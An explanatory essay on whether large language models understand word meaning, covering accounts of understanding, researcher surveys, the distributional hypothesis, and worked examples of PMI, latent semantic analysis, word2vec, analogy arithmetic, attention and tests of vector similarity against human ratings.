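# Whether language models understand as people do, and what vector similarity shows about word meaning

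## What the question is and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways end up with similar lists. Some researchers take this as a sign that the model has learned what the words mean. Others reply that numbers derived from words relate those words only to other words, however well they predict text. The dispute is partly about those lists, partly about what a model does with them, and partly about the word "understand", which philosophers, psychologists and engineers use in different ways.

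Suppose someone asks a chatbot what a tickle is. It answers that a tickle is a light touch, usually on the ribs or the soles of the feet, that makes people squirm and laugh, and that people can hardly ever tickle themselves. Two readers who both know how these systems work disagree about whether the model understands the word. One says it plainly does, since everything in the answer is right and it could answer further questions. The other says it understands nothing, because it has no body and has never felt a tickle. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, use the same word to present the sceptics' case that understanding a tickle means connecting the word with a sensation, and that a model can only connect it with other words.

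The two readers' apparent disagreement involves three separate claims. The first is that the words in the answer have meaning, so that "tickle" is about tickling. This could be true even if the model understood nothing, just as the words in a printed dictionary have meaning although the dictionary does not understand them. The second is that the model understands the words. The third is that its understanding is comparable with a person's. A four-year-old and a neurologist both understand "tickle", though not equally well, and a model might understand it in some sense without understanding it the way either of them does.

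People mix these claims in real debates too. In March 2025 the linguist Emily Bender, who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models, debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author of a paper reporting "sparks" of general intelligence in one such model. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender argued that a chatbot makes sense only because its human readers make sense of it. Bubeck, on the "yes" side, argued that people can judge understanding only by probing a system in conversation. He added that models are intelligent but not in the way humans are, so he did not defend the claim that they understand as people do.

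### From text to numbers

Before a model can process text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that the model reads and predicts. The splits may not fall where a speaker would put them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291, which are only labels.

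For each label, the model then looks up a word vector, also called an embedding, which is the list of numbers it uses to represent the word. These numbers are set during training. Unlike labels, vectors can be nearer to or further from one another, and people commonly interpret nearness as similarity in meaning. The vector also changes with the surrounding text. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the passage. The resulting vector is called a contextual vector and is specific to a single occurrence of the word.

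The entries in a vector are fractions such as 0.4127, which computers store as floating-point numbers. The format works like scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the decimal point. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven significant decimal digits and a 16-bit one about three. Extra digits specify a vector's position more exactly but add nothing about meaning, much as a more exact latitude for a town adds nothing to what one knows about the town.

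Training begins with next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). In an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), the model might give "be" the highest probability after "To be or not to". To produce an answer, the model adds a likely token to the text and repeats the step. Pretraining applies this task to text and code, often trillions of words, and adjusts the network's internal weights whenever the prediction is wrong. The pretrained model can continue a text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, until it behaves like an assistant.

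The argument that a model cannot understand anything because it only predicts the next token commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. It ignores post-training, which rewards more than prediction, and it mistakes the task that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann compare evolution, whose objectives are as simple as staying alive and reproducing, but which led animals to defend territories and form social bonds. This is a good reply to the objection, but it is not evidence that models understand, because the complex abilities that arise from a simple objective may not include understanding.

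The term "language model" has broadened. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, sometimes use it for systems that process images, computer code and commands to other software as well as prose. Arguments about what a model can learn from text alone apply only partly to such systems.

### Terms for meaning and for evidence

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for. "Napoleon", for example, refers to the man who lost at Waterloo. Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols or vectors to things outside language, as seeing and eating strawberries connects a child's word "strawberry" to the fruit. Conceptual role is how a word or concept is used in inference and how it relates to other concepts. For example, anyone who knows what a perpetual motion machine is can infer that it would need no fuel. No such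 machine exists, so the phrase has a conceptual role but refers to nothing, which is why some philosophers doubt that meaning consists only of reference.

Two more terms, "probe" and "intervention", describe ways to study what happens inside a model. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a model has to prefer "are" to "is", although the singular "cabinet" is closer to the verb. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a given fact from the model's internal activity, such as whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. An intervention is a deliberate change to the internal activity, made to test whether the output changes as predicted. If the model uses the information about number, erasing it should cause errors in verb agreement, and Millière and Buckner cite experiments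 in which it did.

Competence is an underlying ability, and performance is what someone or something shows on a particular test. A student who knows the subject but runs out of time has more competence than the mark suggests. The reverse happened with BERT, an early language model, which scored almost as well as people on a test that asks which of two statements fits an argument. Mitchell and Krakauer recount that researchers noticed words such as "not" were clues to the right answers. When the researchers altered the questions to remove these clues, BERT's score dropped to roughly the level of guessing.

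### Three strengths of the similarity account

Claims about what vector similarity shows come in three strengths, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

According to the weak form, how similarly two words are used predicts how similar people judge their meanings to be. Writers use "sofa" and "couch" in much the same contexts, so their vectors are close together, and people who rate the pair will call the words similar. The claim is only that vector similarity correlates with human ratings, which could be true of a system that understood nothing.

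According to the middle form, vectors learned from use can hold what a speaker knows about words, such as that owls are birds or that hot is the opposite of cold. A single measure of similarity cannot capture this knowledge. The angle between the vectors for "owl" and "bird" is the same in either order, yet every owl is a bird and most birds are not owls. But a vector contains many numbers, and a model can compute more from them than one angle. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) defend a view of this kind, arguing that vector-based models give a compelling account of how people represent concepts. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that any sufficiently powerful learner, biological or artificial, that is exposed to enough language learns a compressed model of the world, including much of its causal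 structure.

The strong form is the claim that meaning is nothing but similarity, so how near each word lies to every other determines all the facts about meaning. The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz comes close to this in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, where he describes each point in a model's space as defined only by its position relative to the others, with no meaning stored inside. One can think that meaning consists entirely of relations and still reject the strong form, because implying, excluding and being a part of are all relations between concepts, and none of them is similarity.

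Support for one form is not automatically support for the next. A set of vectors could match people's similarity ratings very well without recording that owls are birds. Even if it recorded everything that speakers know about owls, the model's word "owl" might not refer to owls.

### What would count as understanding

Much of the disagreement remains even when everyone accepts the same facts about a system. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary programs that predict how far a dropped object falls. One looks the answer up in a table of past measurements and gets 83% of the test questions right. The other computes d = ½gt², where t is the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, and gets 76% because the formula ignores air resistance. People who accept all of these facts can still disagree about which program understands falling objects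 better.

If understanding is behavioural success, and the test fairly samples the behaviour that matters, then we should credit the table with understanding rather than the formula. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, rest on roughly this idea. But the result depends on which questions the test includes. Only the formula gives an answer for a time that is not in the table, so if new cases count, we can credit the formula instead, even on a behavioural account. Chen and colleagues note that researchers seldom treat a benchmark score as the understanding itself. They take it as evidence of something more general, and then they need to argue that the score supports that broader conclusion.

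On a different account, understanding requires an internal model of the thing understood. By this standard the formula is better than the table despite its lower score, because it contains the dependence of distance on time, while the table only lists instances of it. Mitchell and Krakauer give an account of this kind for human understanding. They argue that people have concepts, which are mental models of things, situations and themselves. These models include causes, and they allow people to predict from little data, reason about what would have happened otherwise and explain themselves to others. Mitchell and Krakauer judged that the language models of 2022 showed at most limited signs of these abilities. Models have since advanced a great deal (Keller and Eisenmann report, among other results, a gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad), so that judgement needs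 to be tested again. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses a similar account and reaches a more favourable judgement. On Freeborn's account, a system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, if stable principles link that model to the target, and if it predicts reliably. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet these conditions but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding, in part because what they learn unifies the phenomena only weakly.

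The reader who objected that the chatbot has never felt a tickle holds a third view, that understanding needs grounded experience. Chen and colleagues separate this into two requirements. The first is that the system's words or images must have the right causal connection to the thing they represent. An image classifier whose only output is "class 949" can be said to pick out strawberries because people trained it on pictures of strawberries. The second is that the system must have felt what the thing is like. A mother applies this requirement when she tells her teenage daughter that she does not yet know what love is. A model that has only read about strawberries may meet the first requirement, because it is causally connected to them through writers who had seen and eaten them, but it does not meet the second because it has never tasted one.

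Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it is a category mistake to say that a language model understands, if it associates words only with other words. They also ask whether models nonetheless form concepts like those people rely on and, if not, whether vast numbers of statistical correlations could serve the same purpose or amount to a new, nonhuman form of understanding. This last possibility matters when comparing a model with a child or an expert, because the two might score alike but work quite differently. Keller and Eisenmann add that cognitive abilities come in degrees even among people, so failing one task does not show that an ability is wholly absent.

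The decisive evidence also differs between accounts. Tests give direct evidence about behaviour, probes and interventions about internal models, and training records about causal history. There is no accepted measure of felt experience, so anyone who considers it necessary for understanding currently has no agreed way to find out whether a model has it.

### What researchers have thought

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The researchers asked whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% said yes, and 67% said yes for models that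 also learn from images or other data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could in principle measure a model's understanding.

The even split became well known, but the question was about what might be possible rather than about the models of the day, and the survey deliberately left "understand" undefined. Mitchell and Krakauer give the number of respondents as 480, which counts everyone who completed the survey. The published percentages are based on the 327 who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of those eligible. Americans made up 58% of that group and agreed more often than Europeans (61% against 31%), so a sample with fewer Americans might well have shown less than half agreeing.

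For a later survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields. Only 29% agreed that current systems were intelligent. Yet when respondents ticked the qualities that these systems lacked, only 36% ticked language understanding, which Højer and colleagues read as a change since 2022. That reading is shaky, partly because the question and the sample were different from those in 2022. Also, 47% of respondents left "embodiment" unticked, although a system like ChatGPT has no body. Leaving a quality unticked therefore did not always mean that the respondent thought the systems had it, so the 64% who left understanding unticked cannot all be counted as believing that models understand.

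## How text statistics turn words into lists of numbers

The distributional hypothesis is the claim that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. Papers on language models usually credit it to the American linguist Zellig Harris and the British linguist J. R. Firth, but the two made rather different claims in the 1950s.

### What Harris and Firth claimed

Harris wanted to describe a language from the positions in which its elements occur, without first asking what they mean. In "Distributional Structure" (1954), he compared "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, explain that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in nearly all the same surroundings, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some of theirs. Harris inferred from this that the first pair are closer in meaning. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*,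 quotes the general principle: "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution."

That is a claim about correlation, and Harris knew of exceptions. A speaker can report having "bumped into a pole" after a minor accident or after a chance meeting with someone from Poland, so the same surroundings can go with different meanings. Elsewhere he went further and held that the meanings a linguistic structure carries can come only from relations among its elements. But he had already limited linguistics to what is internal to language, which leaves out the relation between "oculist" and actual oculists. Sahlgren argues that, under these assumptions, vectors built from distribution are a complete account of linguistic meaning. Someone who thinks meaning includes reference can accept all of Harris's observations and still reject that conclusion, because the assumptions exclude reference.

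The sentence people quote most often is Firth's "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" It appears in his 1957 essay in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*, just after he discusses the word "ass" in sentences such as "You silly ass!" and "Don't be such an ass!" He argued that "ass" habitually occurs with words like "silly" and "such an", and that this habit, which he called collocation, is one of the word's meanings. He had made the same point in 1951 about "dark" and "night", in a passage that Stubbs (2013) quotes.

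Firth thought collocation was only part of meaning. On the same page of the essay, he warns readers not to confuse collocation with context. Context, for him, included the people taking part, what they do, the objects around them and the effect of what they say, and a full account of meaning had to cover all of these as well as grammar and sound. He also repeats his 1937 remark that parrots manage some of the phonetics of speech "but nothing of speech" itself. So it is a mistake to cite Firth as support for the idea that text alone supplies a word's meaning.

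The wider reading of the sentence came later. Brunila and LaViolette found that most 1990s papers that built word vectors cited neither Firth nor Harris, and that citations of the two multiplied after 2013, when new methods made word vectors popular. They conclude that researchers in the field quote Firth but work in the spirit of Harris. *Back to Bacon* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calls Firth's sentence the implicit slogan of language-model research. It also points out that the idea is much older, since lawyers have long used the maxim *noscitur a sociis* to interpret a word by the words next to it.

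### A worked example

Suppose someone goes through a small collection of text and counts how often "cat", "dog" and "car" each occur within a few words of "feed", "fur", "engine" and "road". These counts are fictitious:

| | feed | fur | engine | road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| dog | 9 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8 |

Each row is already a word vector of four numbers. We can compare two rows by their cosine similarity. We multiply the matching entries, add the results to get the dot product, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. For "cat" and "dog" the dot product is 8×9 + 9×7 + 0×0 + 1×4 = 139. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is √146 for both words, so the cosine is 139/146, or about 0.95. "Cat" and "car" have only "road" in common, and their cosine is 8/(√146 × √145), or about 0.05. The cosine for "dog"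 and "car" is higher, 32/(√146 × √145) or about 0.22, because "dog" appears near "road" more often than "cat" does in this text.

The calculation uses no information about animals or vehicles except the counts. But facts about the world affect the vectors indirectly, because the counts depend partly on what writers choose to mention. For example, cats have fur and cars have engines, so people tend to mention fur when writing about cats and engines when writing about cars.

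Words can also be related in two ways that are easy to confuse. "Cat" and "fur" occur near each other. "Cat" and "dog" have similar rows because they occur near the same other words, even if no sentence contains both. In Sahlgren's example, "the wolf is hungry", "wolf" and "hungry" occur together, while "thirsty" could replace "hungry". Comparing rows finds words that can replace each other, including many opposites, which is one reason a high cosine does not guarantee that two words mean the same thing.

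Raw counts have a drawback, which is that common words have high counts with everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ #(w, c) × N / (#(w) × #(c)) ]

Here #(w, c) is the count for word w with context c, #(w) and #(c) are the totals for that row and column, and N is the total for the whole table. In the example, "cat" has a total of 18, "fur" has 16, and the table adds up to 55. If the words were distributed at random, we would expect "cat" and "fur" to occur together 18 × 16/55 = 5.24 times. They occur together 9 times, which is 1.72 times as often, so their PMI is log₂ of 1.72, or about 0.78. "Car" and "engine" also have a count of 9, but their PMI is 1.69, because "engine" occurs with nothing else in the table. "Cat" and "road" occur together less often than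 expected by chance, so their PMI is negative, about −2.09.

"Cat" and "engine" never occur together, so their entry in the vector would be the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity and useless as an entry. A common remedy is to replace every negative value with zero. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, offer some intuition for this by noting that people easily think of words that go with "Canada", such as "snow", but find it much harder to think of words that don't, such as "desert".

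### Compressing the table

Real tables are enormous. Levy and Goldberg counted words in the English Wikipedia, and their table had 189,533 words on each side, or about 36 billion cells, most of them empty. Rows that long are impractical to use, and the many empty cells are misleading, since two words may never appear near each other simply because the collection of text is too small.

Latent semantic analysis, a method from around 1990, deals with both problems by compressing the table. Landauer, Laham and Foltz (1997), in *Learning Human-like Knowledge by Singular Value Decomposition*, describe four steps. The first is to build a table with a row for each word and a column for each passage, such as a paragraph, and count how often each word occurs in each passage. The second is to take logarithms of the counts and give less weight to words spread evenly over all passages, since a word like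 "the" is little help in identifying a passage's topic. The third, singular value decomposition, rewrites the table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. The fourth is to discard all but the strongest patterns. Each word is then represented by a short list of numbers that records how much of each remaining pattern the word has.

If we do this with the raw counts in the small table above, we get three patterns, with strengths of 17.0, 11.9 and 2.2. The strongest consists mainly of "feed" and "fur", and the next mainly of "engine" and "road". Dropping the weakest leaves each word with two numbers instead of four: cat (11.7, −2.6), dog (12.0, −0.6) and car (3.3, 11.6). The cosine between "cat" and "dog" rises from 0.95 to 0.98, because the dropped pattern contained most of the difference between them. The other two cosines hardly change. Losing that difference is harmless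 if it was an accident of a small sample, but otherwise we have lost real information about the words.

Compression also lets the method relate words that share no contexts. Suppose "kitten" occurs only with "whiskers" and "cat" only with "fur", but "whiskers" and "fur" both occur with many of the same other words. The two contexts then contribute to the same pattern, so "kitten" and "cat" end up with similar vectors. Landauer and colleagues regard this as a kind of induction and found it works best when about 300 numbers, or dimensions, are kept for each word. After training on about five million words from an encyclopedia, the method answered 64% of 80 multiple-choice synonym questions correctly, which was the average score of a large sample of applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries. Landauer and Dumais proposed the method in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*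 (1997) as a theory of how people acquire vocabulary as well as a practical tool.

The method ignores word order, however. It represents a passage as the average of its word vectors, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. Landauer and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot extract anything that depends on syntax, and that because similarity has no direction, it cannot express causal or logical relations.

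### Learning vectors by telling real neighbours from random ones

In 2013 researchers at Google released word2vec, a program that learns word vectors without building a table. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) introduced skip-gram with negative sampling, the version that theorists have since studied most. It learns to distinguish pairs of words that occurred near each other from pairs put together at random.

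At the start, every word gets two vectors of random numbers, one for its use as a word and one for its use as a context. The program then moves through the text. When it reaches "cat" in "the cat licked its fur", it takes "cat" and "fur" as a real pair. It then draws k random words from the vocabulary, such as "gearbox", and pairs them with "cat" as false examples. For each pair, it computes the dot product x of the word vector and the context vector. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts x into a probability that the pair is real, which is near 1 when x is large and positive and near 0 when x is large and negative.

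Then it moves the vector for "cat" a little towards the context vector for "fur" and a little away from the one for "gearbox". The steps are larger where the probability was more wrong, and it adjusts the context vectors in the same way. After many millions of these steps, the vectors for "cat" and "dog" have moved towards many of the same context vectors, so they are close to each other, although no step compared them directly.

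This looks very different from counting, but Levy and Goldberg showed that it aims at nearly the same result. Take one word and one context. In the course of training, the program sees them as a real pair r = #(w, c) times. It also sees them as a random pair about f = k × #(w) × #(c)/N times, since common words come up more often in random draws. The best probability it can assign to the pair being real is r/(r + f), and σ(x) equals this when eˣ = r/f. So at the optimum

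w · c = log(r/f) = PMI(w, c) − log k.

For "cat" and "fur" with one random word per real pair, r is 9 and f is 5.24, so the dot product should be log(9/5.24). Word2vec uses natural logarithms, so this is 0.54, the same quantity as the 0.78 above in different units. With five random words per real pair, it would be 0.54 − 1.61 = −1.07. The program never computes a PMI, but vectors that did its task perfectly would have dot products that match the whole PMI table, shifted down by a constant.

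The equation holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every product to take its best value, and in practice they do not. With k = 5, Levy and Goldberg found that word2vec's score on its training objective was 39.3% away from the optimum with 100 dimensions and 7.1% away with 1,000. When word2vec cannot fit the entire table, it prioritizes frequent pairs, whereas singular value decomposition weights all cells equally. Levy and Goldberg suspected this was why word2vec did better than their compressed PMI table on analogy questions, though not on tests of word similarity.

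The theorem is also about dot products between word and context vectors, while people use the word vectors to compare words with each other. Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that the method gives similar words a large dot product. We still have reason to expect similar words to get similar vectors. If two words have the same PMI with every context, their vectors must have the same dot product with every context vector. When the context vectors point in enough different directions, this is possible only if the two word vectors are identical.

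More recent work covers the realistic case of limited dimensions. In 2025, Dhruva Karkada and colleagues showed that such methods learn the strongest patterns of a table approximately equal to the PMI table. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) builds on this result. The approximation is good enough that *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) computes its word vectors directly from the table, without training. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses the same result to explain how a hierarchy of concepts can arise from these statistics.

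The numbers in word vectors of this kind are a compressed record of which words occur near which. Whether they contain anything worth calling knowledge of meaning depends on how much information about meaning there is in the way words are used. Analogies suggest that there is more than just how similar two words are overall.

### Why "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen"

Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that one can do a kind of arithmetic with word vectors. Take the vector for "king", subtract the one for "man" and add the one for "woman", and the nearest remaining word is often "queen". (By convention the search skips the three words in the question, which makes the task easier than it sounds.)

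We can see why by looking at PMI values for two contexts, "throne" and "herself". Suppose, again with fictitious numbers, that the values are (−1, −2) for "man", (−1, 2) for "woman", (3, −2) for "king" and (3, 2) for "queen". Being royal adds 4 to the value for "throne" for either sex, and being female adds 4 to the value for "herself" whether or not the person is royal. Subtracting "man" from "woman" leaves only the effect of being female, (0, 4). Adding that to "king" gives (3, 2), the vector for "queen", so king − man + woman = queen.

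The example works because each attribute has the same effect on which words appear near a word, whatever its other attributes are. If "herself" is ten times as likely to appear near "queen" as near "king", for instance, it must also be ten times as likely to appear near "woman" as near "man". Taking logarithms turns these equal ratios into equal differences, which the arithmetic depends on.

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) present a theory in which each word has d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not. They assume that each attribute independently affects which other words appear nearby. Under this assumption, the PMI table contains at most d + 1 independent patterns, however many words it covers, and each word's vector is a fixed starting point plus a contribution from each attribute. Analogies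 then hold exactly, however strong each attribute's effect is. Compressing the table without taking logarithms preserves analogies only under much narrower conditions, because products of attributes get mixed into the strongest patterns.

Korchinski and colleagues compared the theory with vectors built from Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a standard set of 19,544 analogies. As predicted, accuracy was higher with logarithms and levelled off as they added dimensions. In simulations, the analogies still came out almost perfectly after the researchers added random noise and deleted 85% of the possible words, which removed more than 97% of the table.

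The program might simply pick up the relation from sentences that mention both words, such as "the king and queen arrived". Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested this for one type of relation at a time. They deleted every sentence that contained both members of a known pair from a collection of about three billion words, then trained word2vec from scratch on the rest. In another version, they replaced each deleted sentence with two new ones, each containing only one of the words, to keep the words about as frequent as before. In the strictest version, they removed every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's whole list, even unpaired words such as "king" and "woman".

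Accuracy on family words, the group that includes "king" and "queen", was 91.1% with the full text. It fell to between 82% and 85% without the pairs, and to between 70% and 73% in the harshest version, which left out about 2.8 million sentences. The program must therefore get most of the pattern from the contexts in which each word appears on its own. For example, "queen" occurs near "herself" and "throne" in sentences that don't contain "king".

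Chiang and colleagues call the overall loss marginal, which fits the family words better than some other groups. When they removed the pairs, accuracy fell from 49.4% to 31.3% for capitals of the world and from 14.1% to 7.7% for American cities and their states. A likely explanation is that thousands of words differ in gender, so the text offers plenty of indirect evidence about it, while much of the evidence that Muscat belongs with Oman is in sentences that mention both.

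The theory of Korchinski and colleagues gives much the same explanation for why the pattern survives. Eight attributes give 256 possible words and a table of 65,536 cells. Only 128 pairs of words differ in gender alone, and these take up 256 cells, or 0.4% of the table. Erasing those cells barely alters the strongest patterns, because every other cell in the rows for "king" and "queen" still reflects their attributes.

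This supports the middle form of the similarity account, that vectors learned from use can hold what speakers know about words. The difference between "king" and "queen" has a direction as well as a size, and a single cosine would discard the direction. But the theory assumes that words have attributes and that these affect how people use them. If that is roughly right, the theory shows how a program could recover the attributes from text, but it doesn't explain what the program would need in order to understand them. Also, not all attributes are independent yes-or-no choices. Korchinski and colleagues mention that some are arranged in hierarchies, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* extends the approach to attributes that vary continuously, such as dates or positions on a map.

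Korchinski and colleagues mention another limit: a word like "bank" has several meanings. Word2vec gives it one vector, which has to represent both the side of a river and the place that lends money. Phrases pose a related problem. Mikolov and colleagues point out that one cannot easily get the meaning of "Air Canada" by combining "air" and "Canada".

### From one vector per word to one vector per occurrence

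Current language models handle this with contextual vectors. Most of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer brings in the surrounding text through a part called attention.

A transformer starts with one fixed vector for each token, like the vectors word2vec produces for words. For every token in the text, it then computes three new vectors, called the query, key and value, by multiplying the token's current vector by three tables of learned numbers. The query represents the kind of information that is relevant to the token, the key represents the kind of information the token provides, and the value represents that information itself. To update "bank" in "the river flooded the bank", the model takes the dot product of the query for "bank" with the key of each token up to and including "bank". It scales these scores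 and converts them into weights that add up to 1, with each scaled score s given a weight proportional to eˢ. It then multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results, and adds the total to the vector for "bank".

A toy version with two numbers per vector shows the effect. The first number stands for money and the second for water, and the fixed vectors are (1, 1) for "bank", (0, 2) for "river" and (2, 0) for "loan". Assume that each token's value is the same as its vector, and that only "river" and "bank" matter. If the score of "bank" with "river" is 2 and its score with itself is 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The weighted sum is 0.73 × (0, 2) + 0.27 × (1, 1) = (0.27, 1.73), and adding this to the original (1, 1) gives (1.27, 2.73). In "the loan came from the bank", the same calculation with "loan" in place of "river" gives (2.73, 1.27).

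The model started with the same vector for "bank" in both sentences and now has two, whose cosine is 0.76. In the sentence about the flood, the cosine between "bank" and the fixed vector for "river" has risen from 0.71 to 0.91, and the cosine with "loan" has fallen from 0.71 to 0.42. Real models use thousands of numbers per vector, few of which have a meaning as clear as "money" or "water". They also repeat the attention step in each of dozens of layers, with several sets of queries, keys and values per layer, and pass each vector through a further network between rounds of attention. Because they also use each token's position, they represent "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" differently.

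In models that generate text, attention covers only earlier tokens. In "the bank of the river", the vector for "bank" cannot reflect "river", which comes later. The vectors from "river" onward can draw on both words, so the model can still continue the sentence appropriately.

The fixed vectors are only a small part of how a language model relates words in context. The vectors for "river" and "bank" don't make one word relevant to the other unless the learned tables for queries and keys produce a high score for the pair. These tables are part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the fixed vectors made up about 0.6 billion weights (50,257 tokens with 12,288 numbers each) out of 175 billion, or less than half a percent.

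To complete "The capital of France is", a model predicts the next token from the contextual vector for the last token, "is". The fixed vector for "is" is the same in every sentence and has nothing to do with France, so attention must bring in information from "capital" and "France". The weights in the later layers then turn the combination into a high probability for "Paris". If all the fixed vectors stayed the same but the other weights were replaced with random numbers, the model would produce gibberish, even though "cat" would still be close to "dog" and "France" as close to "Paris" as before.

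## Vector similarity tested against human judgements

The weak form of the similarity account is easy to test. Researchers take a list of word pairs, ask people to rate how similar the words in each pair are, and compare the average ratings with the cosines. They report the result as a correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

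### How well cosines match people's ratings

WordSim-353, a list from the early 2000s, contains 353 word pairs that people rated from 0 to 10. GloVe is a method that fits word vectors to co-occurrence counts, and the similarities between its vectors had a correlation of 0.76 with these ratings. *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (Lake and Murphy, 2021) reports that GloVe's correlations on several such lists ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. These are good results for a program trained only on text.

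Part of the success, however, comes from confusing association with similarity. The people who rated WordSim-353 gave "clothes" and "closet" 8 out of 10, although the two words are associated rather than similar. In 2015 Felix Hill and colleagues published SimLex-999, a list of 999 word pairs whose raters were told to ignore association. On that list "clothes" and "closet" get about 2, while "coast" and "shore" get about 9 on both lists. Word2vec's correlation with SimLex-999 is only about 0.4, whereas the ratings of any two people correlate at 0.67 on average. Hill and colleagues found that association influenced the models they tested too much, whether the models counted words or predicted them.

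The nearest neighbours of a word show the same problem. In latent semantic analysis, the neighbours of "dog" include "barked", "wagging", "leash" and "kennel", and "saddle" is closer to "horse" than "horses" is. Lake and Murphy point out that someone who mixes up "SUV" and "wheel" is far more confused than someone who mixes up "SUV" and "minivan", who at least has a rough idea of both words. They found newer vectors do much better. In a version of word2vec trained on 630 billion words, the nine nearest neighbours of "dog" are all words for dogs, pets or related animals. Even so, in BERT's fixed vectors, "horse" is closer to "dog" than "puppy" is, and "pig" is exactly as close as "bulldog".

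Opposites are still difficult for vector similarity because people use them in similar contexts. *Word associations and the distance properties of context-aware word embeddings* (Rodriguez and Merlo, 2020) lists the five words closest to "necessary" in BERT's fixed vectors, and they include "unnecessary" as well as "required" and "essential". The cosines alone don't show which of the five reverses the meaning.

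Even when a neighbour is sensible, the cosine does not show how the two words are related. In the large word2vec model, "dog" has a cosine of 0.85 with "dogs" (its plural), 0.79 with "puppy" (a young dog), 0.74 with "canine" (a more general term) and 0.71 with "cat" (a different species). Lake and Murphy acknowledge that a classifier trained on the vectors can often recover the relation.

### Placing words on a scale

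People can compare the same two things in several ways. Dolphins and alligators, for example, are about the same size but not equally dangerous. A single cosine between the vectors for "dolphin" and "alligator" cannot express both facts. *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the vectors still contain both.

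Their method, semantic projection, draws a line from the vector for "small" to the vector for "large" and finds where each animal falls along it. In an example with invented numbers, "small" is (1, 1) and "large" is (4, 2). Subtracting "small" from "large" gives the size line, (3, 1). If "safe" is (3, 1) and "dangerous" is (2, 4), the danger line is (−1, 3). "Dolphin" is (4, 1) and "alligator" is (3, 4). The dot product of each animal with a line gives its position on that scale, up to a choice of units. Both animals score 13 for size, but on danger the dolphin scores −1 and the alligator 9. The cosine between the two animals' vectors, 0.78, doesn't show that they match in size or that they differ in danger.

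Grand and colleagues applied this method to GloVe vectors with 300 numbers each. To make each line less dependent on one choice of words, they averaged over several opposites, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny". They tested 52 pairings of a word group with a quality, including animals by size, sports by danger and cities by cost, and asked 25 people to rate the words in each.

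The median correlation between projections and ratings was 0.47, and 25 of the 52 combinations were above 0.5. The projections did better than chance on both correlation and ordering pairs of words in 32 of the 52. The best result was 0.94, for first names by gender. The worst were −0.15, for cities by cost, and −0.12, for professions by whether people work indoors or outdoors. Disagreement among people does not explain most of the failures, because the average ratings of one half of the participants typically correlated at 0.94 with those of the other half. Given that level of agreement, the projections captured about 27% of the variation they could have captured.

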